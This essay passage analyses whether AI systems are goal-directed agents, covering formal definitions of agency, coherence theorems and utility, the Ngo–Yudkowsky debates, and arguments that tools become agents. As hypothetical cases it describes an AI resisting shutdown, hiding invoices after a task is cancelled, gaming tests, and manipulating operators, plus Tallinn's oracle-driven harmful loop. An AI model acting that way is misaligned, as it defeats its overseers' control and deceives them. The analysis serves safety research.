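The cheese passes the last test, but the mouse's position doesn't, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms identify the right choices and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally. Real systems make mistakes, so the proof establishes much less about them.

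If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, the training process in reinforcement learning is usually an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because it stops changing once training is over. This may seem inconvenient to people who want to know about the finished system, but Kenton and colleagues regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

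*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on this definition, which concerns what a system does, not whether it is conscious.

### How much better than chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. Two of them, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, also worked on *Discovering Agents*. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random:

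score = average of [ln(probability of the choice under the goal) − ln(probability of the choice at random)]

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat. If the system makes several choices, one adds the terms for each. To work out the first probability, MacDermott and colleagues imagine choosers with the same goal, one for each possible level of success. They give each chooser the most random behaviour that would achieve its level, so as to assume as little as possible. They then use the chooser that best predicts the system's behaviour.

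Suppose there are two doors and a system can see which one has a reward behind it. If it opens that door 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is a chooser that also succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The score is:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

Predicting a 90 per cent success rate would give only 0.15. Other systems score as follows:

| How often it opens the rewarded door | Score in nats |
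|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 (ln 2) |
| 80 per cent | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| 20 per cent | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

The last row is correct because a system that never finds the reward must be avoiding it, which is no more likely to happen by accident than always finding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, and the score is zero if the system can't affect the outcome. But the score depends on the size of the problem. Always picking the right door out of three scores ln 3, or about 1.10, while ten independent choices between two doors can score up to 6.93. A higher score may therefore mean only that there were more chances to see evidence of a goal.

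If the goal is unknown, one can try many possible goals and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure with both known and unknown goals on a small grid where a simulated walker had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. When they widened the goal area from one square to four, the score of the best policy for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that it was deliberate. With the goal left open, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the walker kept heading for the nearest goal squares, which fit the narrower goal of reaching only those squares.

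Leaving the goal open is risky because one can nearly always find a goal that fits if it may concern the system's own actions, such as "do exactly what I am doing". MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it would not be very informative to score a language model by the text it outputs. They recommend choosing outcomes that exclude the system's actions, such as positions on the grid.

They also criticize the earlier definition for relying on which variables the researcher labels as mechanisms. One can draw the mouse example with or without separate mechanism variables, and the earlier algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. But their own score covers only the circumstances in which the system was observed. They suggest that seeing how it behaves when circumstances change, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help distinguish its true goals from goals that merely happen to fit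 the observed behavior.

### Does it depend on the frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making some choices, which together they call a reference frame. They start from four conditions for agency, adapted from work in biology and philosophy. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition requires a choice:

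- **Boundary.** A person using a stick may or may not include the stick. A learning program may include its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
- **Source of action.** Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables are in the causal model, a point that Kenton and colleagues also make.
- **Goal.** One can say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. Some principle has to exclude goals like this.
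- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts. It isn't if only a change in the rule counts.

The argument is informal. Abel and colleagues don't define a frame mathematically or prove their main claim, and they describe both as next steps.

### Five systems

The table applies these accounts to a thermostat, a route planner that only displays routes, a chess engine, a language model trained only to predict text, and a coding agent. The coding agent is a language model that was trained with rewards for completing programming tasks and runs in a scaffold that lets it edit files and run tests. The middle four columns correspond, in order, to Dennett, Orseau and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and MacDermott and colleagues. The last column gives the choice of frame that seems to matter most. The verdicts on the thermostat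 mostly come from the papers, and the other verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| System | Does assuming a goal help to predict it? | Agent or device? | Would it adapt? | Does a goal beat chance? | Which choice matters most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | On the edge | Only together with its designers | Yes, for room temperature | Whether the designers are part of the system |
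| Route planner | Yes | Agent, if showing fast routes is a possible goal | To traffic, but not to drivers' reactions | Yes, if drivers follow its advice | Whether the outcome is the calculated time or the real journey |
| Chess engine | Yes | Agent | Only if someone gives it new rules | Yes, for winning | Whether the rules are part of the engine |
| Text predictor | Somewhat | Depends on the possible goals | Not after training | Trivially, for its own text | Which outcomes could be goals |
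| Coding agent | Yes | Agent | Often, within a task | Yes, for passing tests | Whether reacting to an error counts as adapting |

The accounts give different verdicts on the thermostat because some depend only on behaviour and others also depend on where the behaviour came from. If the thermostat always makes the best choice for keeping the room at the right temperature, it scores up to 0.69 nats for each decision to switch the heating on or off, as much as a system that always chooses correctly between two doors. But it would fail the test with the rewired heater, because its designers took the heater's effects into account and the thermostat did not.

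The route planner fails a different part of the test. It shows another route when it receives a report of a traffic jam, but it would do the same if drivers ignored its advice or did the opposite. So by step 3 of the procedure, it isn't an agent with respect to where people drive. It is an agent with respect to its own calculated journey times, since it would stop responding to traffic if its choice of route didn't affect those times. This fits the earlier conclusion that Karnofsky's tool selects its plans for their expected effects but need not select its displays that way. The score of MacDermott and colleagues doesn't detect this difference as long as drivers follow the planner's advice, because the planner then shows exactly what a system that wanted them to arrive early would show.

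Suppose the rules of chess changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins. An ordinary engine would go on trying to checkmate its opponent. If an engine instead read the rules from a file, someone could edit the file, and the engine's search would find moves suited to the new rules. One can describe the edit as informing the engine of a change in the world or as replacing part of the engine, depending on whether one counts the file as part of the engine.

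Whether the text predictor counts as goal-directed depends mostly on which goals are considered. "Give accurate probabilities for the next word" is a far shorter description of what it does than a table of its reactions would be. But if the only candidates are goals about the world outside the text, the device explanation would probably be better. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the finished model is not an agent with respect to the penalty, but the training process is, because a different penalty would have produced a different model.

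Whether the coding agent adapts depends on what counts as adapting. If a command fails, the agent reads the error message and tries a different command. The model's weights don't change, so one can say either that the agent has adapted or that it is following the same fixed policy with a new input.

None of these accounts requires a goal to be stored inside the system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale that does consider this, with a lowest level for purely reactive systems that have no representation of a goal. AlphaGo's policy network might well score low on such a scale, even though Orseau and colleagues regard it as agent-like. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* warns that looking for a stored goal may be futile, because animals can learn to behave in a goal-directed way without representing a particular goal.

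*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) treats two conditions for agency as essentially equivalent. The first is that it is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals, and the second is that the system adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals in a range of general environments. The chess engine suggests that these conditions are different. Nobody could play well against it without assuming that it is trying to win, but it can only play chess. Ward acknowledges that some systems adapt only in narrow environments, but this seems to be a reason to keep the two conditions separate.

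### Numbering the definitions

Chalmers's subscript gambit gives each definition its own term:

- **Goal-directed-1:** people can predict the system better by attributing goals to it than by other methods available to them.
- **Goal-directed-2:** a goal explains its behaviour better than a direct rule from inputs to outputs does.
- **Goal-directed-3:** it would change its policy if its actions had different effects and it could learn about this.
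- **Goal-directed-4:** a goal predicts its behaviour better than chance does.

The thermostat is clearly goal-directed-4. By itself it isn't goal-directed-3, and it is a borderline case of the other two senses. Both Kenton and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues could accept all of this. Their different verdicts on the thermostat are verbal, because they agree about how it works and what it would do if someone rewired the heater. Rosa and Tom's hesitation over whether a thermostat "selects" anything was also verbal, since Rosa was counting the manufacturer and Tom wasn't.

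The coding agent is different, because people may not know what it would do. Suppose that two coding agents pass every test by the usual method, and then someone disables that method. One looks for another route to a passing result, and the other keeps repeating a command it learned in training. Only the first is goal-directed-3 with respect to passing the tests. Engineers who agreed on all four definitions could still disagree about which kind of agent they had built, and would need an experiment to find out. People can also disagree substantively about how often systems with one of these properties have the others, and about which property best predicts harmful behaviour in new situations.

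Dennett wrote in 1971 that our predictions about a chess computer are the same whether we call what we attribute to it beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots". Someone who thinks that none of the four is *really* having a goal, because that takes some further fact, would still have no reason to expect the computer to play differently.

### Relative, like velocity?

If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30, her speed is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. People who argued over which is her real speed would be making the same kind of mistake as Aidan and Evan, who had different elections in mind. But the question of her speed is still substantive, because it has a right answer that we can measure once someone specifies a frame.

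Some of the choices that Abel and colleagues describe have to be made before a question about agency is complete. For example, "Is the thermostat an agent?" is incomplete until we specify whether the thermostat includes its designers, and "Is the route planner goal-directed?" is incomplete until we specify the goal. Kenton and colleagues' procedure or MacDermott and colleagues' score can then give an answer, and people who made different choices can accept each other's answers.

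The other choices are less like choosing a frame in physics. Deciding whether a response to an error message counts as "adapting" is deciding what the word means. It is more like choosing between average speed and top speed than choosing between the train and the ground. Physicists also have a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another (here, add 30), but Abel and colleagues have no such rule yet. So an argument that comes from using different frames may still be verbal if the frames differ over what counts as a goal or as adaptation.

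Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. They are right that we need some principle to exclude the rock's supposed goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. But Dennett's answer about the lectern gives us one, since it excludes goals that add nothing to our predictions, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power could be used to choose frames. The purpose of the question often narrows the choice further. An engineer who worries that a coding agent will cheat has to include the scaffold, because it executes the cheating, and has to treat passing the tests and writing working software as separate outcomes. Which of the two the agent is aiming at then depends on what it does when it can achieve only one.

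## Must a highly capable AI be goal-directed?

Engineers can test a system for goal-directedness only after they have built it, but some people argue in advance that any AI good enough at hard tasks will be an agent-3, choosing its outputs for their expected effects, whatever its makers intended. If they are right, a very capable tool AI is impossible, or at least unlikely. The best-known argument for this view starts from a theorem about rational choice.

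### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as an even chance of an apple or a banana, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery too. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the four axioms roughly as follows:

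- **Completeness.** For any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to an equal chance of Y when both lotteries otherwise give the same thing, Z.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

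An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

To find the numbers, we can set the utility of the agent's favourite outcome at 1 and its least favourite at 0. If it likes apples best and cherries worst, and is equally happy with a banana or a lottery that gives an apple 60 per cent of the time and a cherry otherwise, then the banana's utility is 0.6. A coin toss between a banana and a cherry has a utility of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, so the agent should prefer it to a 25 per cent chance of an apple and otherwise a cherry, but not to a 35 per cent chance.

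The coherence argument uses exploitation to connect the theorem to intelligence and AI, which the theorem itself is not about. Suppose a device holds item A and will pay a cent to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and another to swap C for A. After three trades it has A again and is three cents poorer, and a trader can repeat this until the device runs out of money. No utility function over the three items fits this behaviour, because B would have to score higher than A, C higher than B, and A higher than C.

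Thornley reconstructs the argument as follows. An agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way. Sufficiently advanced AIs won't follow such strategies, so they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Proponents of the argument usually add that such an AI is likely to appear goal-directed, seek resources and resist being shut down.

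### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that maximizing expected utility doesn't make a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, sets out the reasoning in two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed.

The swapping device shows how the first premise can be true. Instead of scoring the three items, we can score whole histories, giving 1 to the history in which the device swaps A for B, B for C and C for A, paying a cent each time, and 0 to every other history. The device then gets the highest possible score, and would have got 0 if it had skipped even one trade. To cover other possible offers, we can give 1 to every history in which the device always follows its swapping rule. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior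 of advanced AI?* (2021) makes the same point, that an agent could have a utility function that ranks whatever it did above everything else.

The theorem allows this because it doesn't specify what counts as an outcome, and sometimes a history is the natural choice. For example, someone might happily pay a cent each evening to swap the next day's fruit, so that she eats an apple on Monday, a banana on Tuesday and a cherry on Wednesday. Nobody is exploiting her, because she is paying for variety.

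The construction also works for a robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator. Its twitches maximize a function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to any other behavior. Yet nobody would expect the robot to seek money or stop people from switching it off, so fitting some utility function doesn't by itself make a system dangerous.

### Two senses of "has a utility function"

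Numbering the meanings shows where the coherence argument goes wrong:

- **Utility-1:** someone can write down a function over whole histories that the system's behaviour maximizes.
- **Utility-2:** the system chooses actions by how well their expected results score on a rule about the state of the world, and the rule ignores which actions led to those results.

Every system has a utility function in the first sense (utility-1), but only agent-3s have one in the second sense (utility-2). An argument that moves from "it maximizes expected utility" to "it will want more resources" switches from utility-1 to utility-2.

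Shah needs only the premise that any behaviour can be described as maximising utility-1. Someone who expects dangerous goals needs a further premise, that capable AIs will care about results in the world and not just about which steps they take. The theorem doesn't establish this premise, though something else might.

In 2021, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked Yudkowsky what a utility function is defined over. In the transcript, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*, Yudkowsky doesn't answer directly but suggests taking agents whose choices supposedly don't fit expected utility and working out how to pump money from them. Ngo then describes an agent that turns down money for the sake of honour. Yudkowsky says one possibility is that honour helps the agent reach some destination. Whether it does depends on why the agent values honour. If it cares about its reputation, it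 should take the money when nobody will ever find out. If it values acting honourably in itself, it will refuse even then, and its utility function has to score its own conduct.

Defenders of the coherence argument can appeal to training instead. A delivery robot that earns points for parcels delivered earns fewer points if it drives in circles, so training will tend to remove any preference for circles. This is a good reply, but it depends on the choice of reward, since training that rewarded driving in circles would produce a robot that did so.

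Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is still pressure toward goal-directedness. The reply that set out Shah's premises also accepts the reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection. It is hard to say what the pressure acts on. The swapping device pays three cents for three swaps, each of which it prefers to make. It has no reason to change unless it also cares about having more money at the end, in which case it already cares about a result. Otherwise the pressure has to come from outside, for instance from a developer who replaces the device with one that keeps its money.

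### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley disputes an earlier step. People often cite "coherence theorems" to show that agents must maximize expected utility or be open to exploitation, but Thornley checked the cited theorems and found none with this conclusion. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve exploitation. In Dutch book arguments, someone whose probabilities break the usual rules will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but these arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

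The completeness axiom is the weak point, because it rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps, where someone has no preference between two options but isn't exactly indifferent either. For example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollars would make them prefer that pot. With the egg and the album, the extra dollar probably wouldn't create a preference.

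A trader could try to exploit the gap. The owner of an egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar without making a trade they disliked. They can avoid this by never choosing anything they like less than something they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Refusing doesn't go against their preferences, because they had none between the egg and the album.

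Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore resist those three as well.

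A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that the title is wrong, since the theorems are real and apply to agents with a certain kind of coherence. This part of the dispute is verbal. If both sides stop using the phrase "coherence theorem", they can agree on what each theorem assumes and proves. The commenter's request for a more compelling case against completeness is substantive. Thornley shows that capable AIs could have gaps in their preferences without being exploited, but this doesn't settle whether training will produce such AIs.

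Thornley and Shah also seem to contradict each other. Thornley holds that one can't represent an agent with incomplete preferences as maximizing expected utility, while Shah holds that one can represent any behaviour this way. But Thornley is talking about the agent's preferences among a fixed set of options, such as the egg, the album and the egg with a dollar, and Shah is talking about the sequence of things an agent does. Both could accept that the egg's owner has a utility function over sequences of actions but not over those options.

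Thornley's point matters in practice because it may allow safer designs. Posting on LessWrong as EJT, Thornley draws on the freedom to have incomplete preferences to propose a "corrigible consequentialist", an AI that plans by consequences but lets people correct it.

### Goals for deciding how to think

*Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the older post that Karnofsky found in 2012, makes a different argument. In it, Yudkowsky answers people who say that an oracle would need no goals because it would just answer questions. He argues that it needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what to learn, extract what matters from its data and pick one answer out of all the possible ones. Almost all arrangements of a computer's memory would fail at this, so something has to steer the machine towards the tiny fraction that succeed.

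Yudkowsky thinks people miss the optimization involved in answering a question because answering doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. Someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" isn't aware of wanting anything. But they first had to buy a watch and, as an infant, learn to turn their head. "You can quibble about terminology," he writes, but the optimization pressure has to be there.

He is right that something has to steer, but it need not be the finished system. Evolution shaped the human eye, for example, though the eye itself has no plans. In machine learning, the training program adjusts a network until its answers are good. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, that process can count as an agent even if the network it produces does not.

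Some systems also direct their own calculations while they run. A chess engine chooses which lines of play to examine first based on how those calculations would affect its choice of move. That makes it an agent-3 with respect to its own calculations. It doesn't follow that the engine would try to obtain a faster computer, because to do that it would have to consider actions off the board.

The argument is stronger for a system that gathers its own information. If an AI chooses experiments or web searches by what they are likely to reveal, it is choosing actions for their effects on the world outside it. LawZero's predictor is meant to avoid this by learning from data that people have fixed in advance.

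Yudkowsky imagines an oracle that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easily answered questions. This plan would make sense if the oracle's goal were to answer as many questions as possible, but creating more users would gain it nothing if its goal were only to answer the question it had been given. Yudkowsky claimed only that giving an oracle the right goal was difficult, not that an oracle was impossible. His argument therefore establishes that capable systems must select for something, but leaves open what that is.

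### Long tasks and wanting

Soares takes a more behavioural approach in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). He argues that the world keeps interfering with long plans, so a system that completes them must keep returning to its target after each setback. Language models at the time were poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and showed few signs of wanting anything. Some people concluded that those who had expected agents were wrong. Soares replied that the models' weakness at long tasks and their apparent lack of wants were the same fact.

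By his definition, an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares calls the connection "almost tautological", and part of it is true by definition. If an AI completes a project despite every kind of obstacle, by this definition it wanted to complete the project, and no experiment could show otherwise. But Soares also makes two claims that don't follow from the definition. The first is that the AI's targets probably won't be exactly what its trainers intended, just as evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people invented birth control. The second is that an AI that is good at overcoming obstacles will treat an attempt to shut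 it down as another obstacle.

An AI organizing a conference might book another venue when the first one floods and find a replacement when a speaker falls ill. If the organizers then cancel the event, one such system might stop at once, while another might keep booking hotels and hide the invoices. Both would have organized the conference equally well if nobody had cancelled it, so success at the task doesn't tell us which system we have. Saying that an AI "wants" to reach a target could mean that it pursues the target for as long as people ask it to, or that it pursues the target whatever they ask. Only the second kind of wanting is a threat to the organizers.

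Soares could answer that training for persistence will tend to produce the second kind, because a general habit of removing obstacles is simpler than one with an exception for people. That may be true, but developers can also train an AI on tasks that get cancelled and reward it for stopping. A critical review posted below Soares's essay similarly argues that an AI could want both to finish a task and to act with integrity, and that the desire for integrity could prevail whenever the two conflict.

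A task's length also matters less than the argument suggests. One of Soares's examples of a long task is writing a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. A novelist can decide on the ending first and then plant clues in the earlier chapters, and nothing unexpected has to happen along the way. A system needs to keep finding its way back to a target only when the task is unpredictable.

AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than in 2023, and researchers have begun to study which abilities this requires. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) tested agents on simple exercises meant to measure qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability exercise correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and three other exercises had correlations above 0.8. These preliminary results fit Soares's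 claim that long tasks require adapting to setbacks. They are weak evidence about whether the agents want things, because better models tend to do better on most tests, and an adaptability exercise doesn't test whether an agent would stop when told to.

### Is a machine that finds plans already dangerous?

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a closely related question in a series of conversations that MIRI published, beginning with *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*. Ngo thought AI might come to understand the world much better than people do while remaining much less agentic than people. He expected, for example, that an AI trained to prove theorems could far surpass mathematicians without having any goals about the real world.

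Yudkowsky largely accepted the example. He thought a non-agentic superhuman theorem-prover was plausible, but he couldn't see how proofs alone would stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. He worried more about an AI that does science, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular effects. He agreed that an AI would be less dangerous if it only analysed data that it had no part in producing.

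Yudkowsky argued that skills carry over from one task to another. Training a system to drive red cars very well, for example, would inevitably make it nearly able to drive blue ones. He thought that designing advanced machines and outwitting people might be similarly close, because both involve working out how to reach a chosen result in a complicated world. Ngo replied that people often treat abilities as inseparable only because they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens. Someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, for instance, might assume that any being that could see could also hear.

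Ngo then proposed a planner that takes a description of a situation, which might be imaginary, and a goal, and writes a plan for getting from one to the other. He thought such a system differed from one that was trying to achieve something in its actual situation. Yudkowsky granted that the planner was a coherent idea and might be somewhat safer. But he described it as "only one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous, because if someone gave it a description of the real world, it would produce plans for the real world without any internal change.

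Much of the confusion was over the word "consequentialist", which both men used for things that aim at consequences. When Ngo asked why a planner couldn't be non-consequentialist about its plans, Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water". Yudkowsky was applying the word to the plan, which is by definition a path to an outcome, while Ngo was applying it to the planner and wanted to know whether it chose its words to influence the people reading them. Without the word, both could say that the planner selects plans for what would happen if someone followed them, as Karnofsky's program also did. That description leaves open whether the planner considers what happens when someone reads the plans.

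They still disagreed about two things. One was whether a plan can be dangerous even if the planner intends no harm. Yudkowsky argued that the danger comes from the difficulty of the work. If a machine finds a way to build molecular machinery that no person could have found, people can't easily check what else the plan would do. A planner that was indifferent to people might choose a design that poisons them because it scored best on the stated criteria. This could happen with a tool as well as an agent, so the argument doesn't depend on the planner having goals of its own.

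The other disagreement was about what training produces. Ngo hoped that developers could train a planner to spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered that a system that spent 1 per cent of its time working out how to kill its operators would be lethal. Ngo suggested comparing the extra reward an AI trained to do engineering would get from modelling people with the extra reward it would get from becoming better at engineering. Yudkowsky objected that abilities can arise without being directly rewarded. Humans, for example, can build nuclear power stations because their ancestors benefited from making hand axes and outwitting each other.

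Ngo's comparison is still useful because developers can change the rewards, but it can't rule out abilities that appear as by-products. Yudkowsky's example shows only that such abilities have appeared once, in a species that lived among rivals, and a network trained only on engineering problems would face different pressures.

### What would change their minds?

After one bans "agent", "goal", "want", "utility function" and "consequentialist", several claims remain that people could test, at least in weaker forms, on systems they can already build:

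| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training for accuracy eventually produces systems that choose answers for their effects | Better predictors shift their answers more when the answers can influence events | Very good predictors answer hypothetical questions accurately and show no such shift |
| Stronger search finds more harmful plans | Hidden harms become more common among the best-scoring plans as search improves | Experts find no increase, even in fields where they can check every plan |
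| Skill at technical work carries over to manipulation | Systems trained only on technical problems quickly learn to deceive people | They surpass experts in their field and remain poor at deception |
| Skill at long tasks brings resistance to being stopped | Agents that complete longer tasks ignore more cancellations | Agents improve at long tasks and still stop when told |

Ngo and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on tests of this kind. In another conversation, they considered giving people who score low on intelligence tests an economics textbook for a month, then comparing their answers with those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from textbooks in that way. He also thought a later model might hold its own in a debate with an economics professor by repeating arguments it had read, yet still be unable to do science. Ngo said this position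 was reasonable but made it harder to find tests whose results they would predict differently.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The complaint is fair insofar as claims about superintelligence cannot be tested until someone builds it. But a claim about how behaviour changes as systems improve can be proved wrong before then. One rival claim, the "hot mess" theory, is that more intelligent things behave less coherently. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* doubts that a pattern among people and animals would hold for AI, which comes into being so differently. The same doubt applies to Yudkowsky's example of the hand axes.

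AI has since made dramatic progress in mathematics, as Ngo expected. This doesn't settle their argument, because Yudkowsky had allowed for such progress and much of it came from general-purpose models trained on far more than mathematics. A better test of his claim about red and blue cars would be to train a system only on mathematics and measure how much further training it needed before it could manipulate people.

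Thornley argues that AIs are unlikely to acquire long-term goals before the reinforcement learning stage of training. Researchers could test this by giving the same long task to copies of a model from before and after that stage, cancelling it halfway through, and seeing which copies keep working on it. The earlier copy may not be competent enough to get halfway, in which case researchers would have to use easier tasks.

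## Will tools be turned into agents whatever their makers prefer?

Even if a highly capable AI doesn't have to be goal-directed, people may turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. This is a forecast about what people will build and buy, so evidence can settle it if forecasters specify which kind of agent they mean.

Some arguments that tools will become agents don't distinguish between senses of "agent". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that "inexorable economic incentives" favour systems that pursue objectives on their own over systems that need a person to manage every decision. But a system that acts without approval is an agent-2, while one that selects actions for their effects is an agent-3, and buyers might want one property without the other. The paper also lists "send this email" among the instructions a tool would execute, although Karnofsky's tool never executes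 anything.

### Tallinn's loop

In his 2011 emails to Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn argued that even a well-behaved oracle would be inherently unstable, because someone could connect it to a trivial "master" program, either deliberately or through a bug. He imagined a program that keeps asking the oracle which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. One could write it like this:

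```
goal = "minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere"
repeat forever:
    data = observe_world()
    packet = ask_oracle("What should I send next?", goal, data)
    send_to_internet(packet)
```

The oracle still only answers questions, but the whole program is both an agent-2 and an agent-3. The loop that could make LawZero's predictor part of an agent works the same way. The scaffold around a language model is a similar loop, usually with a more ordinary goal.

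Karnofsky agreed that the loop would probably work, though he noted that a program that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded, able-bodied person. His main answer was that he expected people to let software act only once they were very confident that this was safe. In his exchange with Tallinn, he wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

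Tallinn then asked about competition. If several groups had such programs, each would be under pressure to improve its program's predictions, sabotage its rivals and cut the time its program spent waiting for people. Karnofsky accepted this but didn't think it mattered much. He thought several reckless groups were very unlikely to be racing each other, because the first to switch on such a program could use it to design superweapons and would probably win at once. He added that a greedy owner would have every reason not to let the AI loose, especially after reading the warnings against it.

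This reply assumes that one group suddenly gets far ahead. It barely addresses ordinary competition, in which several careful companies sell similar products and each loses customers if its product is slower. Gwern Branwen's argument is mostly about ordinary competition.

### The cost of waiting for people

The economic half of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose an AI takes five minutes to work out what to do and a person takes five minutes to check it. Removing the person makes the job twice as fast. If the AI later needs only 30 seconds, removing the person cuts the job from five and a half minutes to half a minute, which makes it eleven times as fast. So as the AI gets faster, removing the person speeds up the job by a larger factor.

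People may also stop adding much to what their tools do. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

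The argument is strong, but speed is only one side of the calculation, because checking also prevents losses:

expected saving from approval = P(the AI makes an error) × P(the person catches it) × loss

Suppose checking a purchase takes a minute, which the user values at 50 cents. If the AI gets one purchase in 100 wrong, the user catches 80 per cent of errors, and each error costs $200, checking saves an average of $1.60 and is worth doing. If the AI improves to one error in 1,000, checking saves only 16 cents, which is less than the minute is worth. So Branwen is probably right that the pressure to remove people grows as AI improves, but it should affect actions whose errors are minor and reversible long before those whose errors are costly.

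This half of the argument concerns agent-2s. A customer who wants to save five minutes has no reason to care how the system selects its actions, except that a system that can't adapt to setbacks will need more help.

### Choosing what to learn

Branwen considers the other half of the argument more important, which is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools because they can choose their own data and decide how to use their computing time.

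Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. With a fixed list of experiments, it needs about 1,000, one for each degree. If it can choose each experiment after seeing the last result, it can test 500 degrees, then 250 or 750, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten experiments are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024. Programs can similarly save computing time by spending more of it on hard questions than on easy ones.

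A fixed dataset may not contain what the system needs. A random collection of robot arm movements would probably include no successful grips, so a robot couldn't use it to learn how to pick things up. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games, but Branwen says it rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never occurred in those games.

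Branwen also offers a self-described trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always match a tool by choosing only to communicate, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it compares only performance. A company that can't tell whether its agent has learned this might reasonably prefer the tool.

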